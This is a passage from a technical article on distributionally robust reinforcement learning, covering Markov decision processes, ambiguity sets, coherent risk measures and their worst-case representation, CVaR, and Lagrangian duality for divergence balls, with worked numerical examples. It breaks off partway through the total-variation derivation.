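# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning: ambiguity sets, rectangularity and coherent risk measures

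## The problem: acting well when transition probabilities are uncertain

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning is the study of sequential decisions when the decision maker knows the probabilities of their outcomes only roughly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions earn the most reward over time, usually with the aim of maximizing expected reward under a single model of the environment. The robust version uses a set of models instead, called the ambiguity set. The goal is to find the policy that performs best under the worst model in the set. The field developed in operations research and borrowed from economics and control theory. It also overlaps with mathematical finance, because coherent risk measures, which are used there to score uncertain payoffs, are also worst-case expectations.

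### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). In each period the decision maker observes a state s and chooses an action a. The process then moves to a next state s′ and yields a reward r(s, a, s′). The probability of this move, P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state and action. The transition kernel P is the full table of these probabilities, with one distribution for each state and action.

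A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind is history-dependent, meaning that it may use every state and action so far, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. Either kind may be deterministic or may be randomised, assigning a probability to each action. A stationary deterministic policy is a lookup table from states to actions. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer such a policy, which is that a hospital would struggle to explain a treatment rule that chooses at random.

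The usual score for a policy is its expected discounted return,

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive periods and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, with 1 excluded. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after any given period and pays nothing more. The value function v(s) is the same expectation for a process that starts in state s. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

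v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

with the sum running over next states s′. The equation turns a problem about whole futures into a problem about one step, since v(s′) already sums up everything that comes after s′.

The unknown v appears on both sides, so the existence of a solution needs proof. The usual proof treats the right-hand side as an operator T that takes any guess at the values and returns a new one. Suppose two guesses u and v differ by at most c in every state. Averaging over next states and maximizing over actions cannot widen that gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so Tu and Tv differ by at most γc. This makes T a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point. Applying T repeatedly (value iteration) approaches that point from any starting guess, and the error falls by at least the factor γ each time. Choosing an action that attains the maximum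 in each state then gives a stationary deterministic policy that no policy of any kind beats from any starting state.

A three-state example from Grand-Clément illustrates the update. From the start state, action a₁ leads to a good state G with probability p and to a bad state B otherwise, while action a₂ swaps the two probabilities. The reward is 1 in G and 0 in B, and both states lead back to the start. With γ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and all values initially zero, the first update raises the value of G to 1 and leaves the others at zero. In the second update, a₁ has value 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.54 at the start state and a₂ has value 0.36, so the start state's new value is 0.54. Further updates add the rewards of later visits, and this value converges to 0.54 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.84.

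### How an estimated kernel misleads

All of this assumes that P is known. In practice, people estimate P by counting past transitions or building a simulator, then solve the MDP as if the estimate were exact. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, described this as current practice and warned that it can seriously degrade performance.

Suppose that in the three-state example the planner estimates p = 0.6 from the data, but the true value is 0.4. The planner chooses a₁ and expects to earn 2.84. The policy actually earns 0.36 / 0.19, about 1.89, while a₂ would have earned 2.84. Choosing a₁ loses only 0.18 on a single pass through the start state, but the process returns there every second period, so the discounted loss adds up to 0.95.

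The same compounding happens in any MDP. The error in a state's value is the error from averaging the next values with the wrong probabilities, plus the discounted error already in those next values. Suppose every row of the kernel is off by at most δ in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), and rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current state and action. For a fixed policy, the total error is then at most γδ / (1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 that is 0.9, on a scale where the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 99 on a scale of 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. These are worst cases, and the error is far smaller in many problems. Mastin and Jaillet's *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* derives upper limits on the reward lost when a planner computes a policy from estimated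 probabilities and the system follows others. The analysis tracks how the errors grow as the computation steps backwards in time.

Optimisation makes matters worse, because the maximum in the Bellman equation favours actions whose values happen to be overestimated. Suppose two actions each reach G with a true probability of one half, and the planner tries each of them four times. Each observed frequency is one half on average, but the larger of the two averages about 0.64. A planner who picks the action with the higher frequency and trusts the estimate will on average expect a value of 3.02 from a policy worth 2.37. The two actions are equally good, so the whole gap of 0.65 comes from the selection.

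Even without any selection, an unbiased estimate of the kernel can give a biased value estimate, since a policy's value depends on products of transition probabilities along a path. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, by Mannor, Simester and colleagues, approximated this bias and the variance with formulas in the transition counts and reward statistics, and tested them on artificial Markov chains and the transaction records of a mail-order catalogue firm. The later *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* uses such formulas to put confidence intervals around the estimated values. A planner can use these intervals to judge how reliable an estimate is, but still has to decide which policy to choose, which is the question the robust objective addresses.

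### The robust objective

Let 𝒫 be the ambiguity set, a set of kernels that the decision maker regards as possible. It typically surrounds a nominal model, the kernel estimated from data or taken from a simulator. The robust MDP is the problem

maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Researchers often picture the minimum as the move of an opponent, nature, who sees the policy and picks the kernel under which it performs worst. In this basic version, nature chooses one kernel at the outset and keeps it, while the policy's actions can depend on everything that has happened so far.

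In a variant of the three-state example, the two actions have separate unknown probabilities of reaching G. The planner has tried a₁ only a few times and estimates its probability at 0.6, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 0.9. It has a long record for a₂ and estimates its probability at 0.5, with a range from 0.45 to 0.55. Under the estimates, a₁ is worth 2.84 and a₂ is worth 2.37. In the worst case, a₁ is worth 1.42 and a₂ is worth 2.13, so the robust choice is a₂. Randomised or history-dependent policies can't guarantee more, because the true probabilities may be 0.3 and 0.45 together, and no policy earns more than 2.13 in that case. If the estimates are right, the planner gives up 0.47 by choosing a₂.

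The value of the guarantee depends on the set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use an observed history of the MDP to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region. If the region contains the true kernel, the true return of every policy is at least its worst-case value, and this includes the policy that the optimisation selects. The robust objective therefore guards against the overoptimistic estimates described above, because with probability at least 1 − β the selected policy's true return is no less than the planner computed.

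The problem is well posed under mild conditions. Grand-Clément shows that the return varies continuously with both policy and kernel, because rewards beyond a distant horizon contribute little and the return up to that horizon is a polynomial in finitely many probabilities. So some policy attains the best worst case, though it may need memory, and each policy has a worst kernel if the ambiguity set is closed. Finding either one is harder. The return is generally not convex in the kernel, because it contains the same products of probabilities that bias the estimates, so standard convex optimisation methods do not directly apply to nature's problem.

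Most of the theory therefore restricts the shape of the ambiguity set. A set is sa-rectangular if nature can choose the next-state distribution separately for every state-action pair. It is s-rectangular if nature can choose separately for every state, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may be linked.

### Chance, ignorance and the two uses of an ambiguity set

The robust objective contains both an expectation and a minimum, which handle different kinds of uncertainty. *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides by Petrik (2023), uses the example of a farmer deciding which pesticide to spray and how much. The expectation averages over aleatory uncertainty, such as the weather, which is random even to someone who knows the climate perfectly. The minimum covers epistemic uncertainty, such as how the pests respond to a given pesticide, which is a fact the farmer does not know.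 The farmer cannot easily learn it by experiment, because one trial takes a year, a failed crop may be catastrophic and no reliable simulator exists. Iyengar, following the decision analysts, reserves "uncertainty" for randomness with known probabilities and calls the other kind "ambiguity", hence the term "ambiguity set".

Even when the model is known, policies with the same expected profit can differ in risk. Petrik shows three policies that each have an expected profit of 1,000 dollars a season but very different spreads around it. A farmer who fears bad seasons would want to penalise the spread, even with no uncertainty about the model. This concern about risk is mathematically close to concern about model uncertainty, because a coherent risk measure is a minimum expected value over a set of distributions. But the set has a different meaning, since under a risk measure the farmer need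 not believe that any of the alternative distributions is true.

Ambiguity sets have two main uses, which differ in how the size of the set is chosen. The first is to cover error in estimating a single true kernel from data it generated. Statistical methods can then determine the size of the set, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second is to cover differences between the training environment and the environment of use, as when a robot learns in a simulator and then works in a real warehouse, or when the pests become resistant after the trials. More data from the training environment do not shrink this set. Its size is a judgement about how far the world may depart from the model, and it has no associated confidence level.

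A rough estimate of the ambiguity set's size can still be useful. In a path-planning example, El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) report that a robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time even when they had only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty. This is a single example, and the worst case over a guessed set is informative only if the real environment lies near that set.

The two uses also call for different models of the adversary. A fixed but unknown kernel suits the first. A drifting environment may suit a model in which the adversary chooses transition probabilities anew at each visit to a state. Iyengar mostly analyses this model, though he regards it as inappropriate where the true probabilities never change.

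### From max-min policies to learning from samples

Researchers have studied unknown transition probabilities for nearly as long as they have studied MDPs. Silver (1963) wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Ten years later, Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated it both as a game and in Bayesian terms. For the game, they adapted policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, to a hostile nature (max-min) and a friendly one (max-max). The two resulting policies also gave lower and upper bounds for the Bayesian version.

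White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the distribution for each state and action by a finite set of linear inequalities. These can express statistical confidence limits or a verbal judgement that one outcome is more likely than another. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, used lower and upper bounds on each probability and reward, and computed an interval for each state that contains its value under every MDP within the bounds. They also used the bounds to represent how much similar states differ when a modeller merges them into one.

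Iyengar objected that earlier work did not explain where the ambiguity sets should come from, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving the ordinary one. Two lines of research addressed these problems at about the same time. Iyengar (2005) took the idea of rectangularity from the economists Epstein and Schneider and used it to justify a robust Bellman equation. Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the other approach in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* and a longer journal article in 2005. Iyengar credits them with the first sets based on confidence regions and the first efficient algorithms for those sets, but faults their 2002 technical report for overlooking the role of rectangularity. Both lines of research found that robustness adds little computation when the sets are suitable. Wiesemann and his co-authors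 then based the set on an observation history and gave an explicit probability that it contains the true transition probabilities.

In these works the planner estimates a model, builds an ambiguity set around it and solves the resulting problem. Later research moved towards learning a robust policy directly from samples, without first specifying the whole kernel. Petrik's example is *Robust reinforcement learning using offline data* by Panaganti and colleagues (2022), where "offline" means the data already exist and the learner cannot collect more.

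Claims about robust policies rest on several kinds of evidence that cannot replace one another. A representation theorem or duality result proves that two problems are equivalent under stated axioms, so a method for one solves the other, but it does not determine which ambiguity set to choose. Fixed-point and game theorems establish that an optimal policy exists and what form it takes, given the shape of the set and the order in which the players move. Robust control provides similar results for an opponent who is penalized for distorting the model. A counterexample can refute a general claim with one small MDP, but it does not show how often the problem arises in practice. Hardness proofs concern the worst instances of a problem, so particular applications may be easy. Sample-size theorems establish how much data is enough, or how much any method must have, provided the data arise as the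 theorem assumes. Only experiments can show whether a chosen set protected a policy in a particular environment, and their results apply to other environments only as far as those resemble the one tested.

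## Representation theorems: a coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation

A risk measure condenses a random reward into a single number, so that a decision maker can rank uncertain prospects. Candidates include the mean, the worst outcome, a low quantile, and the mean less a penalty for spread. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. They examined existing methods, including the SPAN margin system, the rules of the American securities regulators and methods based on quantiles. They also found that every coherent measure is the lowest expected reward over some fixed set of distributions. This is the worst-case expectation that a robust decision maker uses, although the four properties do not mention model error.

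### Losses, rewards and signs

In finance, the risk ρ(X) of a position with random payoff X is the smallest amount of capital the holder must add to make the position acceptable to a supervisor. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) builds the theory on this definition. A position with a higher payoff needs less capital, so ρ(X) falls as X rises.

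A planner who maximises reward will find it simpler to reverse the sign and use φ(X) = −ρ(X), so that higher is better. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) made this change in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* and called the result a risk-adjusted value, the largest sum the holder could take out of the position and still leave it acceptable. Reversing the sign turns the highest expected loss into the lowest expected reward, and convexity into concavity.

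Papers on optimisation often use a third convention, in which the random variable is a cost Z and a larger ρ(Z) is worse. Their results carry over by setting φ(X) = −ρ(−X). Pichler and Shapiro (2012) use this convention in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*. Their level α for CVaR (conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst fraction λ of outcomes) is 1 − λ in the notation used here.

### The four axioms

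Let X and Y be random rewards defined on the same outcomes. A coherent risk measure φ satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least Y in every outcome, then φ(X) ≥ φ(Y).
- Translation invariance: φ(X + c) = φ(X) + c for every constant c.
- Positive homogeneity: φ(tX) = tφ(X) for every t ≥ 0.
- Concavity: φ(tX + (1 − t)Y) ≥ tφ(X) + (1 − t)φ(Y) for every t between 0 and 1.

Artzner et al. use superadditivity, φ(X + Y) ≥ φ(X) + φ(Y), instead of concavity. The two are equivalent given homogeneity, because φ(X + Y) = 2φ((X + Y)/2).

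Monotonicity rules out the mean minus the standard deviation. A free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, so it scores −2. Having no ticket scores 0, so a planner using this measure would refuse the ticket even though accepting it carries no risk of loss.

Translation invariance puts the score in the same units as the reward, so a sure payment of c is worth c. It excludes the mean loss E[min(X, 0)], which gives sure rewards of 5 and 10 the same score of 0. Föllmer and Weber note that the actuary Hattendorf introduced this measure in 1868, with the opposite sign.

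Homogeneity means that a change of currency rescales every score without changing the ranking. The entropic risk measure, which is closely tied to the exponential costs of robust control, lacks this property, so Petrik considers it often impractical.

Concavity requires that mixing two prospects never scores worse than the average of their separate scores. Low quantiles, which banks call value at risk, violate it. Suppose each of two investments loses 1 with probability 0.04, and they never lose together. The 5 per cent quantile of each is 0, because the probability of a loss is below 5 per cent. A portfolio with half a share of each loses 0.5 with probability 0.08, so its 5 per cent quantile is −0.5. Spreading the risk therefore gives a worse score than holding either investment alone. The quantile also doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold, so either investment could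 lose a million with probability 0.04 and still score 0.

Variance, with its sign reversed so that less variance scores higher, is concave but fails the other three axioms. The free lottery ticket scores −9 against 0 for no ticket, because variance penalises gains as well as losses. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the variance unchanged, and doubling the reward quadruples it.

| Score of X | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Homogeneous | Concave |
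|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst outcome | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR at level λ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean loss, E[min(X, 0)] | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk measure | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Quantile (value at risk) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Minus the variance | no | no | no | yes |

Four of these scores fail exactly one axiom each, and each fails a different one. So no axiom follows from the other three.

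### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are n possible outcomes. A random reward is then a list X = (x₁, …, xₙ), and for any list of weights q = (q₁, …, qₙ) let q·X stand for q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ. When q is a probability distribution, q·X is the expected reward under q. The theorem states that φ is coherent if and only if there is a nonempty closed convex set U of probability distributions such that

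φ(X) = min over q in U of q·X.

The set U is the risk envelope of φ.

The proof that a worst-case expectation is coherent is short. Let φ be the minimum expectation over some set of distributions. If X is at least Y in every outcome, its expectation is at least as high under every q in the set, so φ(X) ≥ φ(Y). Adding c to the reward adds c to every expectation, and multiplying the reward by t ≥ 0 multiplies every expectation by t, so the minimum changes in the same way. For concavity, let q be the worst distribution for the mixture tX + (1 − t)Y. The mixture's score is t(q·X) + (1 − t)(q·Y), which is at least tφ(X) + (1 − t)φ(Y) because q·X ≥ φ(X) and q·Y ≥ φ(Y). The argument works for any set of distributions, with an infimum in place of the minimum if the set is not closed.

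The other direction starts from the axioms and has to produce the set. Consider all pairs (X, y) with y ≤ φ(X), that is, all points on or below the graph of φ. Concavity makes this region convex. Choose any reward X₀. The point (X₀, φ(X₀)) lies on the boundary of the region, so some hyperplane touches the region there and has all of it on one side. The hyperplane cannot be vertical, because φ has a value for every X. It therefore has a slope q, and

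φ(X) ≤ φ(X₀) + q·(X − X₀) for every X.

Homogeneity gives φ(0) = 0 and φ(2X₀) = 2φ(X₀). Putting X = 0 in the inequality yields q·X₀ ≤ φ(X₀), and putting X = 2X₀ yields φ(X₀) ≤ q·X₀. So q·X₀ = φ(X₀), and the inequality reduces to φ(X) ≤ q·X for every X. Let U be the set of all weights q that satisfy this reduced inequality. Since X₀ was arbitrary, every X has some q in U with q·X = φ(X), so φ(X) is the minimum of q·X over U.

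We still need to show that these weights are probabilities. Let X equal 1 in outcome i and 0 elsewhere. By monotonicity its score is at least φ(0) = 0, so qᵢ = q·X ≥ 0. Now let X equal 1 in every outcome. By translation invariance its score is 1, so the weights sum to at least 1. A reward of −1 in every outcome has score −1, so the weights sum to at most 1. Finally, U is closed and convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each X.

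If a score violates an axiom, its set of weights has a corresponding defect. On a fair coin toss with payoffs x₁ and x₂, the mean minus two standard deviations is the smaller of 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ and 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₁. Each pair of weights sums to one but includes a negative weight, because the score is not monotone. The mean loss E[min(X, 0)] is the minimum of q·X over all weights q between zero and the true probabilities, so the weights can sum to anything from 0 to 1.

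In an MDP, the outcomes can be the next states s′ after action a in state s, with reward X(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′). If U is the ambiguity set for that row of the transition kernel, the worst expected value over U is a coherent risk measure of X. Aversion to risk and doubt about the model can therefore lead to the same one-step calculation.

### CVaR worked by hand

Suppose the reward is 0, 5 or 10 with nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and let λ = 0.4. The mean is 5.5. The worst 40 per cent of outcomes consist of the probability mass of 0.2 at reward 0 and a mass of 0.2 from reward 5. The CVaR is their average, (0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 5) / 0.4 = 2.5.

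The envelope of CVaR contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/λ times its nominal probability. Here 1/λ is 2.5, so the caps are 0.5, 1.25 and 0.75. The worst distribution gives the lowest reward as much probability as its cap allows, then the next lowest, until the total is one. Reward 0 gets its full 0.5, and reward 5 gets the remaining 0.5, which is under its cap. The worst distribution is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and its expected reward is again 2.5.

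A third formula, suited to optimisation, defines CVaR as the largest value, over all numbers z, of z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / λ. In the example the maximum is at z = 5, where the expression equals 5 − 1/0.4 = 2.5, while z = 0 gives 0 and z = 10 gives −1.25. Petrik warns against a popular shortcut, the mean of all outcomes at or below the quantile, which is wrong for discrete rewards. Here the quantile is 5, and the shortcut gives 2.5 / 0.7, or about 3.57, because it counts all of the probability at reward 5, although only part of it belongs to the worst 40 per cent.

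The level λ controls the size of the envelope. At λ = 1 no probability can exceed its nominal value, so the nominal distribution is the only member and CVaR equals the mean. As λ falls the caps rise, and once λ is 0.2 or lower the envelope includes the distribution that puts all the probability on reward 0. A planner can also read the level as a bound on model error. Maximising CVaR at level 0.4 guards against every model in which no outcome is more than 2.5 times as likely as estimated.

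### Sets that give the same measure

The envelope in the example is a polygon with five corners: (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.25, 0, 0.75) and (0, 0.25, 0.75). The expected rewards at these corners are 5, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Every other member of the envelope is a weighted average of the corners, and its expected reward is the same weighted average of the corners' expected rewards, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The five corners alone therefore define the same CVaR as the whole polygon, for any reward.

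A set of distributions and its closed convex hull (the smallest closed convex set that contains it) give the same risk measure. Two different closed convex sets always give different measures, because if q belongs to only one of them, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a reward whose expectation is lower under q than under any distribution in the other. A modeller who lists a few scenarios therefore also guards against every weighted average of them. This holds for a single draw, where the expected reward is linear in the distribution, but not in general for the return of an MDP.

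### Infinite outcome spaces

With infinitely many outcomes, the hyperplane argument still produces weights, but they may not form an ordinary probability distribution. For example, suppose the outcomes are the positive integers, each with positive nominal probability, and the score of a bounded reward is the limit inferior of its values as the outcome number grows. This score satisfies all four axioms. Changing the reward on finitely many outcomes doesn't change the score, so a distribution in its envelope would have to give every outcome probability zero, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one.

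A continuity condition excludes such cases. Föllmer and Weber state it for bounded rewards with a reference distribution that fixes which events are impossible. In terms of rewards, it requires that whenever a sequence of rewards falls towards X, the scores fall to φ(X). The example violates this condition because a reward that equals 1 on all outcomes beyond the nth and 0 on the rest falls to zero at every outcome as n grows, but its score stays at 1.

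Even with this condition, a worst distribution may not exist. Suppose the outcome is a uniform draw between 0 and 1, the reward is the draw itself and the measure is the worst outcome, so the score is 0. Distributions concentrated near 0 bring the expected reward arbitrarily close to 0, but none with a density attains it. A worst distribution exists for every bounded reward exactly when, for any sequence of rewards that rises to a bounded reward X, the scores also rise to φ(X). If the rewards may be unbounded but have a finite pth moment, for some finite p ≥ 1, and φ is finite for all of them, then both this continuity and a worst distribution are guaranteed.

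These points matter for MDPs with continuous states. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, describe each ambiguity set by densities relative to a reference distribution. They bound the size of the densities, so the set is compact if it is also closed in a suitable sense. An expected reward that varies continuously over a compact set attains its minimum, so there is a worst distribution for nature to choose. They chose the weak* topology, which defines closeness between distributions, to obtain the link with risk measures.

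### Penalties in place of hard sets

Homogeneity is the most disputed axiom. Föllmer and Weber object that it keeps an acceptable position acceptable at any multiple of its size, which is questionable in finance. They report that three groups independently proposed dropping it: Heath; Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin; and Föllmer and Schied. Dropping homogeneity gives a concave risk measure, or a convex one when the score measures losses.

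The proof above needs only a small change. Concavity still provides a hyperplane at X₀ with slope q, and its inequality rearranges to φ(X) − q·X ≤ φ(X₀) − q·X₀ for every X. Let the penalty α(q) be the largest value of φ(X) − q·X over all rewards X. Then the inequality shows that φ(X₀) = q·X₀ + α(q) for this q, and by the definition of α no other q gives less. Hence

φ(X) = min over q of [ q·X + α(q) ].

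Monotonicity and translation invariance make the penalty infinite for any weights that are not a probability distribution. Nature may now choose any distribution with a finite penalty, but the penalty is added to the planner's expected return. An implausible model, which has a large penalty, is therefore the worst case only if its expected return is low enough to offset that penalty.

A coherent risk measure is the special case in which the penalty on each distribution q is either zero or infinite. If φ(X) exceeds q·X for some reward X, multiplying X by t > 0 multiplies the gap by t, so the penalty is infinite. Otherwise, the largest gap is 0, attained at X = 0, so the penalty is zero. The distributions with zero penalty form the risk envelope.

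Suppose, for the rewards 0, 5 and 10, that nature can choose the nominal model at no penalty or (0.5, 0.5, 0) at a penalty of 2. Nature picks the second, because its score of 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 is below the nominal mean of 5.5. If all rewards are ten times smaller, the nominal model gives 0.55 and the other gives 2.25, so the score is the nominal mean. If they are ten times larger, the score is 25 + 2 = 27, close to the worst case of 25. The planner therefore relies on the nominal model when the stakes are small and guards against error in it when they are large, whereas a coherent measure applies the same proportional caution at every scale.

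A natural penalty is a measure of distance from the nominal model. Relative entropy, for example, gives the entropic risk measure. A hard limit on the distance instead gives a coherent risk measure whose envelope is a ball around the nominal model.

Economists derived the same two formulas from axioms about preferences. Föllmer and Weber explain that expected utility follows from the classical axioms of rational choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened those axioms and obtained the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions, which applies a coherent measure to utility instead of money. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened them further and obtained the version with penalties. These results give the worst-case form some support that does not depend on the needs of financial supervisors, though it does depend on accepting the axioms.

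### Law invariance and mixtures of CVaR

The four axioms allow a measure to treat equally likely outcomes differently. Suppose two outcomes each have nominal probability one half, and the envelope contains only the distribution (0.7, 0.3). A reward of 10 in the first outcome and 0 in the second scores 7, while the reverse scores 3, although both are an even chance of 10 or nothing under the nominal model. A planner who suspects that the model errs in one direction may well want this. A law-invariant measure would score both the same, because it depends only on the reward's distribution under the nominal model.

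A theorem of Kusuoka describes all coherent measures with this property, provided the outcome space has no atoms, which means that any event can be split into less likely ones. On such a space every law-invariant coherent measure has the form

φ(X) = inf over μ in M of the average of CVaR at level λ, with λ drawn from μ,

where M is a set of probability distributions over levels. An example with a single μ is half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.4, which gives 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 4 for the rewards 0, 5 and 10.

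If the score depends only on the distribution of the reward, rearranging a weighting in the envelope among equally likely outcomes gives another weighting in the envelope. The worst arrangement puts the heaviest weights on the lowest rewards, so only weightings that decrease from the worst outcome to the best matter. CVaR at level λ weights the worst fraction λ of outcomes by 1/λ and the rest by zero, and any decreasing weighting is a weighted average of CVaR weightings at different levels. In the example, the worst 40 per cent of outcomes get weight 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 and all others get 0.5.

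M is not unique. For example, adding the mean to a set that already contains CVaR at level 0.4 doesn't change the worst case, because the mean is never lower than that CVaR. But Pichler and Shapiro prove that there is always a smallest closed set, contained in every other closed set that represents the same measure. If the measure is built from a single mixture, the smallest set contains only that mixture. In terms of rewards, CVaR is also the highest law-invariant concave measure that never exceeds the quantile at the same level, a result that Föllmer and Weber state for losses.

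The condition on atoms is necessary. With two outcomes of probability 0.4 and 0.6, two different rewards can never have the same distribution, so every risk measure is law-invariant. One such risk measure is the expectation under (0.3, 0.7), which assigns 0.7 to a reward of 0 in the first outcome and 1 in the second. The nominal mean of that reward is 0.6, and no mixture of CVaRs can exceed the nominal mean, so Kusuoka's form cannot represent this risk measure. The transition rows of a finite MDP have atoms, so Kusuoka's form applies to them only if the risk measure is the restriction of a law-invariant risk measure on a larger, atomless space.

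### The choice of set and the single period

The axioms do not determine which envelope to use. The set containing only the nominal distribution gives a coherent measure, and so does the set of all distributions. For the rewards 0, 5 and 10, the first set gives a score of 5.5 and the second gives 0, and CVaR reaches every value in between as λ varies. Law invariance restricts the form of the measure but does not determine the mixture of CVaRs. A planner has to choose the envelope on other grounds, such as data, judgement or a preference for caution.

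The theorem also covers only one evaluation of one random reward. For rewards that arrive over several periods, *Dynamic coherent risk measures* adds an axiom of dynamic consistency, which requires that judgements at different times do not contradict each other. CVaR of the total reward does not satisfy this axiom.

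## Duality in stochastic optimisation: ambiguity sets defined by a distance

Planners usually specify a risk envelope by choosing a nominal distribution p, a measure of distance and a radius ε. The envelope is the ball of all distributions within ε of p, and the planner guards against the worst of them. Finding that distribution directly requires a search over n probabilities, one for each outcome, and value iteration repeats the search for every state and action at every update. Lagrangian duality reduces the problem to a search over one or two numbers.

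### From moments to balls

The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field and traces it to a 1958 study by Scarf, in which a newsvendor must decide how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early work mostly used ambiguity sets like Scarf's, which contain all distributions with given moments. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions even when data are plentiful.

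Ben-Tal and co-authors (2013) and Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016) instead used neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, which shrink to that distribution alone as their radius falls to zero. Research on robust MDPs had already used some of these neighbourhoods. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that the 2005 algorithms of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui covered sets based on relative entropy.

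A ball can also surround a distribution over models. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) treats the transition probabilities and rewards as random. Nature chooses their joint distribution from an ambiguity set, which can combine a distance limit with moment information. The balls below are simpler because each surrounds a single row of the transition kernel.

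### The general dual

Many common distances are phi-divergences. Each is built from a convex function f on the nonnegative numbers with f(1) = 0. Suppose for now that every outcome has positive nominal probability pᵢ, and let wᵢ = qᵢ/pᵢ be the factor by which nature changes it. The divergence of q from p is

D(q, p) = Σ pᵢ f(wᵢ).

Nature minimises the expected reward Σ pᵢwᵢxᵢ, subject to two constraints: the new probabilities must sum to one, and the divergence must be at most ε. The Lagrangian method replaces each constraint with a price. With a price z on total probability and a price θ ≥ 0 on divergence, nature's objective becomes

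z − θε + Σ pᵢ [ wᵢ(xᵢ − z) + θf(wᵢ) ].

For any q in the ball, this is at most the true expected reward, because the first constraint contributes zero and the second contributes θ(D(q, p) − ε), which is not positive. Its minimum over all nonnegative weights is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. That minimum is easy to find because each weight now appears in its own term. Define the convex conjugate f*(t) as the largest value of tw − f(w) over w ≥ 0. The smallest value of each bracket is then −θf*((z − xᵢ)/θ). Choosing the prices that give the highest lower bound yields

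min over q in the ball of q·X = max over z and θ ≥ 0 of { z − θε − θE[ f*((z − X)/θ) ] },

where E is the expectation under the nominal model, and θ = 0 stands for the limit as θ falls to zero. The two sides are equal because nature's problem is convex and, when ε is positive, the nominal model satisfies the divergence limit with room to spare. Kuhn and colleagues prove the corresponding result for continuous outcomes, under mild conditions.

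Any values of z and θ give a lower bound, so a planner who stops the search early can only underestimate the score. The best θ is the rate at which the score falls as the radius grows. Since the formula depends on X only through its distribution under the nominal model, every such ball gives a law-invariant risk measure.

If θ is fixed and the term θε is left out, the formula gives the score when nature is penalised θ per unit of divergence. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) relates these balls to the optimised certainty equivalent, in which a planner takes a sure amount z now and values the remainder X − z with a concave utility function. If f is zero up to 1/λ and infinite beyond it, then f*(t) = max(t, 0)/λ, and the dual becomes the formula for CVaR as a maximum over z.

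The examples below use the rewards 0, 5 and 10 again, with nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 3.5.

### Total variation

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences |qᵢ − pᵢ|, which corresponds to f(w) = |w − 1|/2. A ball of radius 0.1 lets nature move a total probability of up to 0.1 between outcomes. Nature moves the full 0.1 from reward 10 to reward 0, which gives the distribution (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and a score of 4.5.

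In the dual, f*(t) is the larger of t and −1/2 when t is at most 1/2, and is infinite otherwise. The second case limits how large z can be for a given θ. Writing c for z + θ/2 and choosing the smallest allowed θ leaves a single unknown:

worst case = max over c of { E[min(X, c)] − ε(c − min X) }.

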